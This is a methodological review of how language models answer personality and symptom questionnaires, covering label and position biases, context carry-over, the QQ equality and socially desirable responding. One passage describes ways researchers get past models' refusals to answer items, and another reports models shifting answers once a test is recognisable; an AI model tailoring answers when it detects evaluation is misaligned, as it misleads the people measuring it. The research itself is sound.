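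Schelb and colleagues used the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions. Each has four options numbered from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for worse symptoms. In a second version, they reversed the options and renumbered them so that higher numbers meant milder symptoms, and then converted the answers back to the original scale. The models answered as fictional people identified only by a title and a surname.

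With the standard order, GPT-4o mini scored in the range for a mild mood disturbance and a Llama 3.1 model in the range for moderate depression. Both scores fell significantly with the reversed order, enough to change the severity category. A Qwen 2.5 model scored in the normal range with the standard order and slightly higher with the reversed one.

A preference for the last option or the highest number would explain the first two results, because it would make a model look more depressed in the standard version and less depressed in the reversed one. Qwen's small change fits a weaker preference for the first option or the lowest number. Since the last option had the highest number in both versions, the test can't show whether the models preferred a position or a number.

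#### What remains after randomising the order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured the preference for "A" in 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that asks about matters such as sex, health insurance and employment. For a question with $k$ options, they defined

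$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{“A”}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{“A”})$ is the probability of choosing the label A, averaged over the possible orders of the answers. An unbiased model would choose each label equally often, so its A-bias would be zero. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers moved the label A to other positions in the list, so it was at least partly a preference for the letter.

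Averaging over all orders of the answer options cancels this bias. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but it was still nearer to equal probabilities on 19 of the 25 questions.

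A model that always chooses A gives every answer the same average probability across answer orders, because each answer is labelled A equally often. A model that is indifferent between the answers gives the same result. Both would look moderate on every trait of a personality questionnaire, so the researcher has to look at each order separately to tell them apart.

A model has no sex or health insurance to report when it answers the census questions. Strong label effects on those questions therefore don't prove that the effects are equally strong on personality items, because training may have given the model some basis for describing itself.

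### Scale points, forced choice and open answers

Changing the number of points on the response scale should stretch or compress the scores without changing which models score high. There is little evidence on this for personality questionnaires. In Lu and colleagues' work on value judgements, described earlier, replacing an 11-point scale with a yes/no question reduced support by more than a simple conversion should.

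Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested five changes known to affect people's survey answers: removing a middle option, asking a leading question that invites agreement, replacing "not allow" with "forbid", reversing the options, and adding a "don't know" option. They tested seven models from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5, sampling 50 answers per question. As a control, they added typing errors and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people's answers.

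When a questionnaire drops the middle option, people shift to the mild options on either side. Most of the models trained with human feedback shifted the same way, and more strongly than the base Llama 2 models. This is weak evidence of a human-like process, because answers that were in the middle have to move to another option, and the mild ones are the closest in meaning.

No model followed the human pattern on all five changes, and every model reacted significantly to some of the errors, such as typos or scrambled letters. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but such errors still changed its answers on the questions for three of the five effects. The Llama 2 chat models reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, but where both reacted to the errors, the chat models' reactions were 81% larger on average.

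People are also easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but in seven of the nine models uncertainty had no relation to the size of the shift. Tjuatja and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier research and did not ask people the same questions, so their study is better for comparing the direction of shifts than their size. It still gives good reason not to explain a model's shift psychologically just because people shift the same way.

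#### Ranking statements instead of rating them

In a forced-choice test, the respondent ranks several statements by how well they fit. A respondent who would agree with all of them still has to rank one last, so a general tendency to agree has no effect. If a trait drives the answers, its ranking relative to the other traits should be similar in both formats.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared ranking with rating in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They divided a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO into blocks of three statements that the models had rated as similarly desirable, each about a different trait. The models ranked the statements in each block, shown in all six possible orders, and separately rated every statement from 1 to 7.

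The rating scale and the forced-choice test both gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism and extraversion, though extraversion was much lower in the forced-choice test. GPT-3.5 differed from the other models on the rating scale but resembled them in the rankings, which would be expected if its ratings had an unusual bias that ranking removed.

Li and colleagues also reported higher consistency for forced choice (0.78 to 0.93 across the six models) than for ratings (0.33 to 0.85), but the two indices measure different things. The rating index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between the forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed averages. GPT-4o's value of 0.733 means an average gap of about 1.9 points, which is a large directional bias. The forced-choice index is the share of the six orders in which the model gives its more usual ranking of two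 statements.

The forced-choice index can't fall below 0.5, the value for a model that always ranks the top-listed statement first. A model that ranked at random would get about 0.66. GPT-4o's 0.923 is well above both, which is good evidence that its rankings depended on the statements. This score doesn't show that forced choice is more reliable than rating, because Li and colleagues didn't calculate the same kind of consistency for the ratings.

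Rankings also lose information. If conscientious statements usually come first, statements about other traits must rank lower, even if the model would endorse them strongly. Two models can produce the same ranking even when one accepts every statement and the other rejects nearly all of them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a graded form of forced choice, also with statements matched for desirability.

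Changing the answer format can preserve the direction of correlations across personas. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways to handle the character's feelings. When ratings from 1 to 5 replaced the choice, every statistically significant correlation between a personality trait and a strategy kept its direction. For example, more conscientious characters expressed their feelings less openly in both formats. This shows that GPT-5.4 portrays such characters consistently, but its own default score could still change with the format.

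#### Open answers

Open questions have no answer options. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the BFI as open questions for their LMLPA system and used a second language model to score the replies. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* uses a format between open questions and fixed options, in which the model completes a sentence with a word for how strongly or how often something applies.

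These methods avoid the first model's bias toward a letter or position. The scoring model may have its own biases, so researchers also have to test it with reordered and reworded scoring instructions. Agreement with human raters on the same replies would be better evidence.

### Reading the answer

If a model has a clear answer, the option with the highest first-token probability should match the one in its written reply.

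*My Answer is C* compared the answer option with the highest first-token probability to the answer in the model's written response, using 414 questions about public issues and Llama 2 and Mistral models. With a loosely worded instruction, the two answers disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but a considerable part had other causes.

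One cause was the example "Answer: C", which the prompt used to show the answer format. With this example, C was the option with the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt gave a strict instruction and no example. The model's written answers were more evenly spread, so the example had distorted them less than it distorted the probabilities.

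In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose two readings agreed and were about equally robust. But some of the apparent stability may come from refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the opinion questions, and a refusal counts as the same answer whatever order the options are in.

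Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between average BFI scores from written answers and those from probabilities. Averages can agree even when many individual answers differ, if the differences cancel out. Correlations between items depend on the individual answers, so a study that uses these correlations should report how often the two methods disagree. Written answers are the better measure of how a model behaves with users.

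#### Refusals and forced output

*Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (2024), a review, describes how researchers get past a model's refusal to answer by telling it to reply only with a number, rewriting items in the third person, or giving it a role in the prompt. Each method also changes the question. For example, a model that rates "people who worry about things" may be describing people in general rather than itself.

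Requiring a fixed output format is less intrusive. Schelb and colleagues found that the share of replies they couldn't match to an option fell from 2.0% to 1.2% when they gave more explicit instructions and asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format. No model refused to answer in that version.

Constrained decoding blocks every token except the valid answer options. Serapio-García and colleagues used it for models whose probabilities they couldn't read directly. It always produces an answer, even when the model would otherwise have refused, and that answer may then depend on the model's preference for a position or label. A separate run without the constraint shows how often the model refuses.

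#### Reasoning before the answer

If a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning and is weak evidence of which option it will choose. The probabilities of the answer options after the reasoning depend on what the model has just written, which may differ between runs. Researchers therefore have to sample several complete replies and compare the final answers.

Tjuatja and colleagues had models write an explanation before answering and found that this changed the results little. Those models date from 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

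### A worked counterbalancing design

Counterbalancing means using each version of the format equally often, so that a preference for one end of the list raises some scores as much as it lowers others. A small design with two option orders and two sets of labels can separate a trait from several response habits.

Suppose a researcher gives one model the 60 extraversion items of the IPIP-NEO-300 in four versions, with every item in a fresh context. The versions combine two sets of labels (1 to 5 or A to E, always in that order down the list) with two orders of options (starting with "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree"). The researcher scores each answer by its meaning, with 5 for "strongly agree", and averages the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, without reversing any scores. As in the test with items worded in opposite directions, the trait estimate is 3 plus half the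 difference between the two averages (forward minus reverse), and the lean is the mean of the two averages minus 3. The averages here are invented.

| Labels | First option | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Trait estimate | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | strongly disagree | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 5 | strongly agree | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| A to E | strongly disagree | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
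| A to E | strongly agree | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The lean has two parts. Let $a$ be the tendency to agree and $p$ the pull towards the bottom of the list. When "strongly agree" is at the bottom, the two work together, and when it is at the top they work against each other:

$$b_{\text{disagree first}} = a + p \qquad\qquad b_{\text{agree first}} = a - p$$

So $a$ is half the sum of the two leans and $p$ is half their difference. With numbers, $a$ is (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1 and $p$ is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. With letters, both are 0.1. This model agrees slightly too readily with either type of label, and its lean towards the bottom of the list is three times as strong with numbers as with letters.

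The order of the options doesn't affect the trait estimate here, because its effects on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancel out. With numbers as labels, a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given 3.9 or 3.3, depending on the order. Changing the labels changes the estimate by 3.5 − 3.3 = 0.2. Averaging all four versions gives 3.4, but the researcher should also report the 0.2 difference.

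The researcher can judge whether the 0.2 shift could be due to chance by calculating the shift for each item, averaging over the two orders and changing the sign for reverse-keyed items. If these 60 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of about 0.10, so 0.2 is roughly two standard errors from zero.

The design doesn't fully separate labels from positions, since 1 and A are always at the top. Adding versions with the letters scrambled would show whether the model's choice depends on the letter or its position, as it did in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

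A researcher testing several models should run each one in all four versions. If letter labels lower some models' scores and raise others', the ranking depends on the labels, and any correlation calculated from a single version may too.

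## Question order and earlier answers in the context window

The order of the questions and the model's earlier answers can affect the scores when all the items share one conversation, as can changes in wording or options. If each item starts a new conversation instead, a change in its wording or options affects only the answer to that item.

### Choosing a fresh or a shared context

Let $q_t$ be the item in position $t$, $x_t$ the answer to it and $S$ the setting, which includes the model and its instructions. In fresh contexts, the probability of a completed questionnaire is a product with one separate term per item:

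$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(x_t \mid q_t,\, S)$$

Shuffling the items only rearranges the terms, so the order of the questions can't matter. In a shared context, each term also depends on everything before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(x_t \mid q_1, x_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, x_{t-1},\, q_t,\, S)$$

By the 50th item, the model's input contains 49 questions and 49 answers in the same format. Language models are good at continuing patterns in their input, an ability known as in-context learning. A model can therefore copy its own earlier answers, for example by continuing a run of 4s, which creates correlations between items.

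Researchers still have reasons to use a shared context. One is cost, because using a fresh context for each item means repeating the instructions and any persona description every time. In one survey used in *SCBO* (2026), the repeated text averaged 491 tokens per question, while the question itself averaged 71.

The other reason is realism, since people rarely ask a chatbot only one question. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared chatbots' answers in full conversations with their answers to the same final message sent alone, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. The answers in full conversations also scored higher for user satisfaction, 3.80 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Much of this dependence on context is useful because a final message may make little sense without the earlier ones, whereas a questionnaire item should make sense by itself.

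#### How this differs from human memory

People also remember their earlier answers. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) note in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that for many questions we expect a person to repeat an answer when asked again, even if another question comes in between. Earlier questions can also affect people's answers to different ones. In a 2008 American poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of people who had just answered a question about President Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't.

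On human personality tests, though, item order matters little. A person who has just called herself talkative has decades of other evidence about how talkative she is, whereas a language model has whatever its training left in its parameters, plus an exact transcript of its earlier answers. A researcher can also delete or rewrite that transcript and ask the next question again, which is impossible with a person's memory.

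### Earlier answers made models more consistent

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave a 120-item Big Five questionnaire to seven models from 2023 and 2024, both in fresh contexts and with all earlier questions and answers visible. They repeated it with three orders of the answer options, then with three versions of the instruction, and other changes. The table shows the percentage of items that received the same score in all three versions.

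| Model | Option order, fresh | Option order, shared | Instruction, fresh | Instruction, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12 | 59 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45 | 91 | 53 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 | 41 | 46 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 43 | 26 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 26 | 39 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 36 | 13 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 67 | 43 | 43 |

When earlier answers were visible, agreement across option orders rose for every model and doubled for GPT-4-Turbo. Agreement across different instructions rose from 13% to 77% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell for three models, including GPT-4-Turbo.

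The shared context also changed the models' answers. In a closer analysis of four of the models, Sandhan and colleagues found the largest shifts in Big Five profile for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, the two models whose agreement across option orders had improved most. Each model therefore had a different profile for each type of context, and the greater repeatability of the shared-context profile doesn't make it more accurate.

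#### Why this consistency is not evidence of a trait

If a model answered "agree" to the first item, whatever it was, and then copied that answer 119 times, its answers would match 100% across all the versions without depending on any trait.

Two features of the test would help a model that copies its earlier answers appear consistent. All three versions presented the questions in the same order, so copying would build up through the same sequence each time. The letters also kept their meanings when the options moved, with A always standing for the strongest agreement. A model that copied the letter B from its earlier answers would therefore express the same opinion in every version, even if it ignored both the item and the position of the options.

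Sandhan and colleagues found evidence that the models were learning from their earlier answers. They limited how many of its recent questions and answers GPT-3.5-Turbo could see, and as they raised the limit, its scores moved closer to its scores with the full history. They also compared answers to 38 pairs of similar items and 73 pairs of opposite ones, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Models were consistent on the similar pairs but less so on the opposites. Either copying earlier answers or a steady tendency to agree would produce this pattern.

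An outside standard could show whether shared context makes scores more accurate. Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had rated. With shared context, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, while random answers had an error of 8.21. Accuracy therefore improved slightly, but far less than one would expect from the gain in consistency. The test covered only characters that people had rated, and no such ratings exist for a model's own default character.

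#### Replacing the earlier answers

Sandhan and colleagues tested how strongly models follow their earlier answers by rewriting the conversation so that every earlier answer appeared to be the middle option, (C). The models normally chose that option for only two or three of the 120 items.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to the middle option for every item. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for about 30 to 35 items and gave other answers to the rest. Sandhan and colleagues concluded that the GPT models were still relying on an intrinsic personality.

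The result shows that something other than the transcript influenced the GPT models. It could have been the content of the items, or a preference for the letter B, which would also keep a model from choosing C. A long, unbroken run of Cs is an unusually strong pattern, so the two models that followed it might copy less from a normal, varied set of answers.

Question order divided these models in the same way. Sandhan and colleagues presented the items in random order, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The two GPT models kept stable profiles, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait. Copying earlier answers could explain the larger changes under grouping, because a model that repeats an arbitrary first answer would then repeat it throughout one trait instead of across all five.

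### Random orders in a larger set of models

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) used 250 random question orders, which show how much scores vary across possible orders better than a few fixed ones can. Its framework, PERSIST, covers models from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters and over two million responses. The models answered the 44-item BFI and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main tests, the temperature was zero and earlier answers stayed visible, so differences between runs came from question order.

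Reordering the questions alone could shift personality scores substantially. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a single item if it answered 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth. That variation is modest for one item but matters more if many items on a scale shift together.

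Some of the improvement with size may also come from the scale's limits, as Tosato and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models gave more extreme answers, scoring higher on traits such as agreeableness and lower on psychopathy, and an answer already at 5 can only move down.

They also rewrote items that assume the respondent is human, for instance changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so unsuitable items can't fully explain the instability.

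#### Does a visible history help or hurt?

Tosato and colleagues compared shared and fresh contexts using paraphrased items rather than reordered ones, since order has no effect when each question is asked in a fresh context. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made responses much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger ones.

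This seems to contradict the general improvement that Sandhan and colleagues reported, but the two studies mostly agree on paraphrasing in Llama models. In CAPE, a visible history lowered the share of matching answers from 55% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but raised it from 47% to 73% for the 70-billion model and from 54% to 63% for the 405-billion one. Most PERSIST models are small, while most CAPE models are large or proprietary.

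Size does not fully explain these results. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less consistent across paraphrases when its history was visible, and four models are too few to establish a threshold at 50 billion parameters. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the effect of earlier answers also depends on the system prompt and the model's post-training release, so a model that passed an order test may need retesting after an update.

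#### Reasoning made answers less consistent

Tosato and colleagues found that answers from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more when the models reasoned before answering. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, variability increased with the amount of reasoning. These tests used a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling added to the variation caused by question order.

Yet reasoning made individual answers more certain for most of the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. The researchers measured certainty by perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by its probability, so a value of 1 means complete certainty.

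A model's answers can vary widely across runs even when each answer is almost certain given the reasoning before it. For example, when rating itself on "is talkative", a model might conclude in half of the runs that it writes long replies, which makes a 4 almost certain, and in the other half that it speaks only when spoken to, which makes a 2 almost certain. Each answer then has a perplexity near 1, but because the uncertainty is in the reasoning, the answers have a standard deviation of about 1 across runs.

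Sandhan and colleagues saw a similar problem in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they tested separately. Its agreement across runs fell from 64% to 14% when its earlier answers were visible. They suggest that the model sometimes tried to match its earlier answers and sometimes looked for the pattern a user might expect.

### Stable self-reports in long conversations

The earlier text in a conversation can be something other than a questionnaire. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model described a typical workday in an 18-turn conversation with a neutral partner.

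The model completed a 12-item symptom questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also served as observers, rating the symptoms evident in the conversation so far without seeing the persona instructions. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
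| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but observers' symptom ratings fell over time for the high and moderate personas. For the high persona, the decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT-5.1. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the personas were stable.

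The self-reports had an advantage because the persona description was still in the model's context whenever it filled in the questionnaire. The model could base its answers on that description, regardless of how it had behaved in the meantime. The stable scores therefore show that models can reliably give answers that match a description in their context.

The drop in the observers' ratings is harder to interpret. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversations may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to appear, or that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Agreement among the raters also fell, from a reliability of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. In a separate check, five psychologists' ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings, but that check used 20 short narratives instead of long conversations.

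### The Clinton–Gore poll and the QQ equality

Researchers can study order effects in more detail with only two questions, because there are just two orders and, for yes/no questions, four combinations of answers. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

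When the question about Clinton came first, 50% of respondents called him honest, and 60% then said the same of Gore. When the question about Gore came first, 68% called him honest, and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, found a regularity in these shifts. The table gives the proportions for the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions.

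| Clinton honest? | Gore honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| yes | no | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| no | yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| no | no | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The order changed how many people called both men honest, but it hardly changed how many gave the two men different answers. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is the condition that this second proportion is the same in both orders. For questions $A$ and $B$ with answers $y$ and $n$, written in the order in which people gave them, the test statistic is

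$$q = \big[p(A_yB_n) + p(A_nB_y)\big] - \big[p(B_yA_n) + p(B_nA_y)\big]$$

The equality holds if $q = 0$. With $A$ for Clinton and $B$ for Gore, the poll gives

$$q = (0.0447 + 0.1767) - (0.1991 + 0.0255) = 0.2214 - 0.2246 = -0.0032$$

The standard error is about 0.028, so the difference is well within chance.

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The model represents a person's beliefs as a vector, which changes when the person answers the first question, before the second is asked. It predicts $q = 0$ without any parameters to fit. The prediction held in five of the six datasets they tested. In the exception, a poll about two baseball players with $q = 0.15$, the interviewers gave background information before each question, which violated the model's assumption that only the first question and its answer affect the second. *Auditing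 Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that later work found the equality held closely across 72 datasets.

#### Copying can produce the same result

Satisfying the QQ equality doesn't show that a respondent follows the quantum model. In *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II*, Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016) found that the Clinton–Gore data strongly violate another equality that holds in a simple version of that model. More importantly for language models, Kang proves that plain copying also satisfies the QQ equality.

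Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances of a yes to each question when it comes first. The two answers can differ only if the respondent doesn't copy, so the probability that they differ is

$$(1 - r)\big[p_A(1 - p_B) + (1 - p_A)\,p_B\big]$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves this unchanged, so $q$ is exactly zero. The order still affects the answers, because copying changes the "yes" rate for $B$ by $r(p_A - p_B)$ when $B$ comes second. If $p_A$ is 0.5, $p_B$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.5, the rate for $B$ falls from 70% to 60%.

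Simple copying of earlier answers doesn't explain order effects in people well. It predicts larger shifts for pairs of questions whose "yes" rates differ more, but Kang reports almost no such relationship in the human data. A language model with its earlier answers in its context window is much more likely to copy them, and it could pass the same test for that reason.

The test can reveal one kind of uneven copying. If a respondent repeats "yes" with probability $r_y$ and "no" with probability $r_n$, Kang's result becomes

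$$q = (r_n - r_y)(p_A - p_B)$$

With the same "yes" rates, a respondent who repeats 60% of yeses and only 20% of noes would have $q = (0.2 - 0.6)(0.5 - 0.7) = 0.08$. But $q$ would be zero if the two questions had equal "yes" rates, so a researcher needs pairs with clearly different rates to detect the uneven repetition.

### When answers are nearly certain

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using 18 pairs of questions, most taken or adapted from past surveys. Kang recorded the model's probabilities for each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer into the transcript in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of each pair of answers, including pairs the model would rarely produce by itself.

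Thirteen pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it, but the model's answers were too certain for these results to identify a mechanism. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% of its probability on one option in over half of the measurements. Its answers were still nearly certain for seven of the eight pairs in which it was asked to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll.

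If the model always gives the same answers when the questions come in a given order, those two answers either always match or always differ, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. A value of 0 might mean only that the model said yes to both questions in both orders, and a value of 1 might come from a single answer changing with the order.

Such flips can depend on the labels. For 13 pairs, Kang labelled the answers A and B and then swapped the letters. In four of them, the swap changed whether the model passed. In another, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, for an average of 0.18.

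The comparison with people is also imperfect because the percentages measure different things. In the Gallup poll, 50% means that half the respondents said yes, and each of them may have been sure of their answer. A language model's 50% would describe indecision within a single respondent. A group of different models or personas would be more like a poll, but as Kang notes, violations in opposite directions could then cancel out in the average.

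Kang tested one small model in one answer format and doesn't claim the result holds for others. But checking for near-certain answers is easy and useful in any study that treats a model's probabilities like survey percentages.

### A procedure for testing order and carry-over

To test whether a model's extraversion score depends on the other answers in its context, a researcher should first get a baseline by asking each question in a fresh context, using several wordings and both directions of the answer scale. The researcher should also record the probability of the chosen answer where possible. If most of these probabilities are close to 1, repeated sampling will add little information, and the variation has to come from the different wordings and formats.

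The second step is to ask all the items in a shared context, in a new random order each time. If an item's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders, its average over 50 orders has a standard error of about 0.07. The researcher can then compare each item's average with its baseline and see how much the answer varies between orders.

The third step is to change the earlier answers while keeping the questions. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which studies how context affects factual answers, replaces the model's earlier reply with "I have noted the question." If the next answer still differs from the baseline, the cause is either the earlier questions themselves or the longer conversation.

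The researcher can also insert invented answers, as Sandhan and colleagues did. Extreme answers are more informative than the middle option if the next item is worded in the opposite direction. Suppose the earlier items are all forward-keyed, such as "is talkative", and the next one is "tends to be quiet", for which the baseline answer is 2. The table shows what three kinds of model would answer.

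| Earlier answers | Model that ignores them | Model that copies the number | Model that keeps the character consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replaced by a neutral reply | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| All 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A forward-keyed item such as "is outgoing" couldn't distinguish the last two models, since both would answer 5 after a run of 5s. A real model may show both tendencies, which can partly cancel. The researcher should therefore test both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, then repeat the test with the scale reversed so that 5 means strong disagreement.

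If the answers change, replacing one earlier answer at a time can show which ones are responsible. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this for ordinary conversations, neutralising a single reply while replaying the user's messages as recorded. In a questionnaire, the change might come from the most recent answer, which would suggest simple repetition, or from an earlier one about the same trait.

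If a model copies numbers from its earlier answers, researchers should ask it each question in a fresh context, because correlations between answers from a shared context will partly reflect the copying. The same applies to a model that stays consistent with the character its earlier answers suggest. Its answers may look like those of a coherent person, but a model that answered as an extravert would have given equally coherent introverted answers if the researcher had inserted introverted answers earlier in the context.

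Sometimes the answers barely vary between orders but differ from the fresh-context baseline, so item order can't explain the gap. Possibly, seeing many items together makes it more obvious that the text is a personality test, which can push answers towards the socially desirable end of the scale. In that case, the fresh-context score is the better estimate of how the model answers an isolated question, since the shared-context score applies only to models in the middle of a questionnaire.

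If the averages match the baseline but scores vary widely between orders, the researcher can use the average over many orders but not the score from any single one. The researcher should still use the fresh-context answers to calculate correlations between items.

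## Socially desirable answers and recognised tests

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Wording items in both directions reveals a tendency to agree, and reordering the options reveals a preference for a number or a position, but neither method reveals social desirability. Someone who wants to seem kind agrees with "I am kind" and disagrees with "I am cruel", as a kind person would.

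The table shows average answers to these two types of item, along with trait and bias estimates calculated, as before, from the half-difference and half-sum. The numbers are invented.

| Respondent | Items like "I am kind" | Items like "I am cruel" | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, accurate | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Average, agrees too readily | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1 |
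| Average, gives desirable answers | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Very kind, accurate | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0 |

The test corrects the score of the respondent who agrees too readily, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two respondents. A low bias share in a group of models therefore wouldn't show that their scores reflect traits.

Social desirability also creates correlations between trait scores. Most people consider agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness desirable and neuroticism undesirable. Suppose respondents' tendency to favour desirable answers has variance $\sigma_s^2$ and is unrelated to their real traits. The covariance between any two of the first four trait scores then rises by $\sigma_s^2$, and the covariance between each of them and neuroticism falls by the same amount. If this tendency varies enough between respondents, the five separate traits would look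 like one dimension running from bad to good.

### Scores that shift as more items become visible

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of varying size, each in a new conversation. GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on every trait as the batches grew from one item to 20. The last column gives the change in standard deviations of human scores.

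| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. For the other models, Salecha and colleagues compared batches of one and ten. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, but Llama 2 by only 0.18.

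The effect persisted across several checks. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, which makes memory of the exact wording an unlikely cause. Randomising the items and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference. The shift was 0.81 points on the standard questionnaire, 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed, and 0.38 points when every item was reverse-keyed using negations.

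The negations are a more likely cause of that drop than a growing tendency to agree. If that tendency were the cause, the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should fall between the shifts on the two one-directional versions, but it was at least as large as either.

#### Tests on later models

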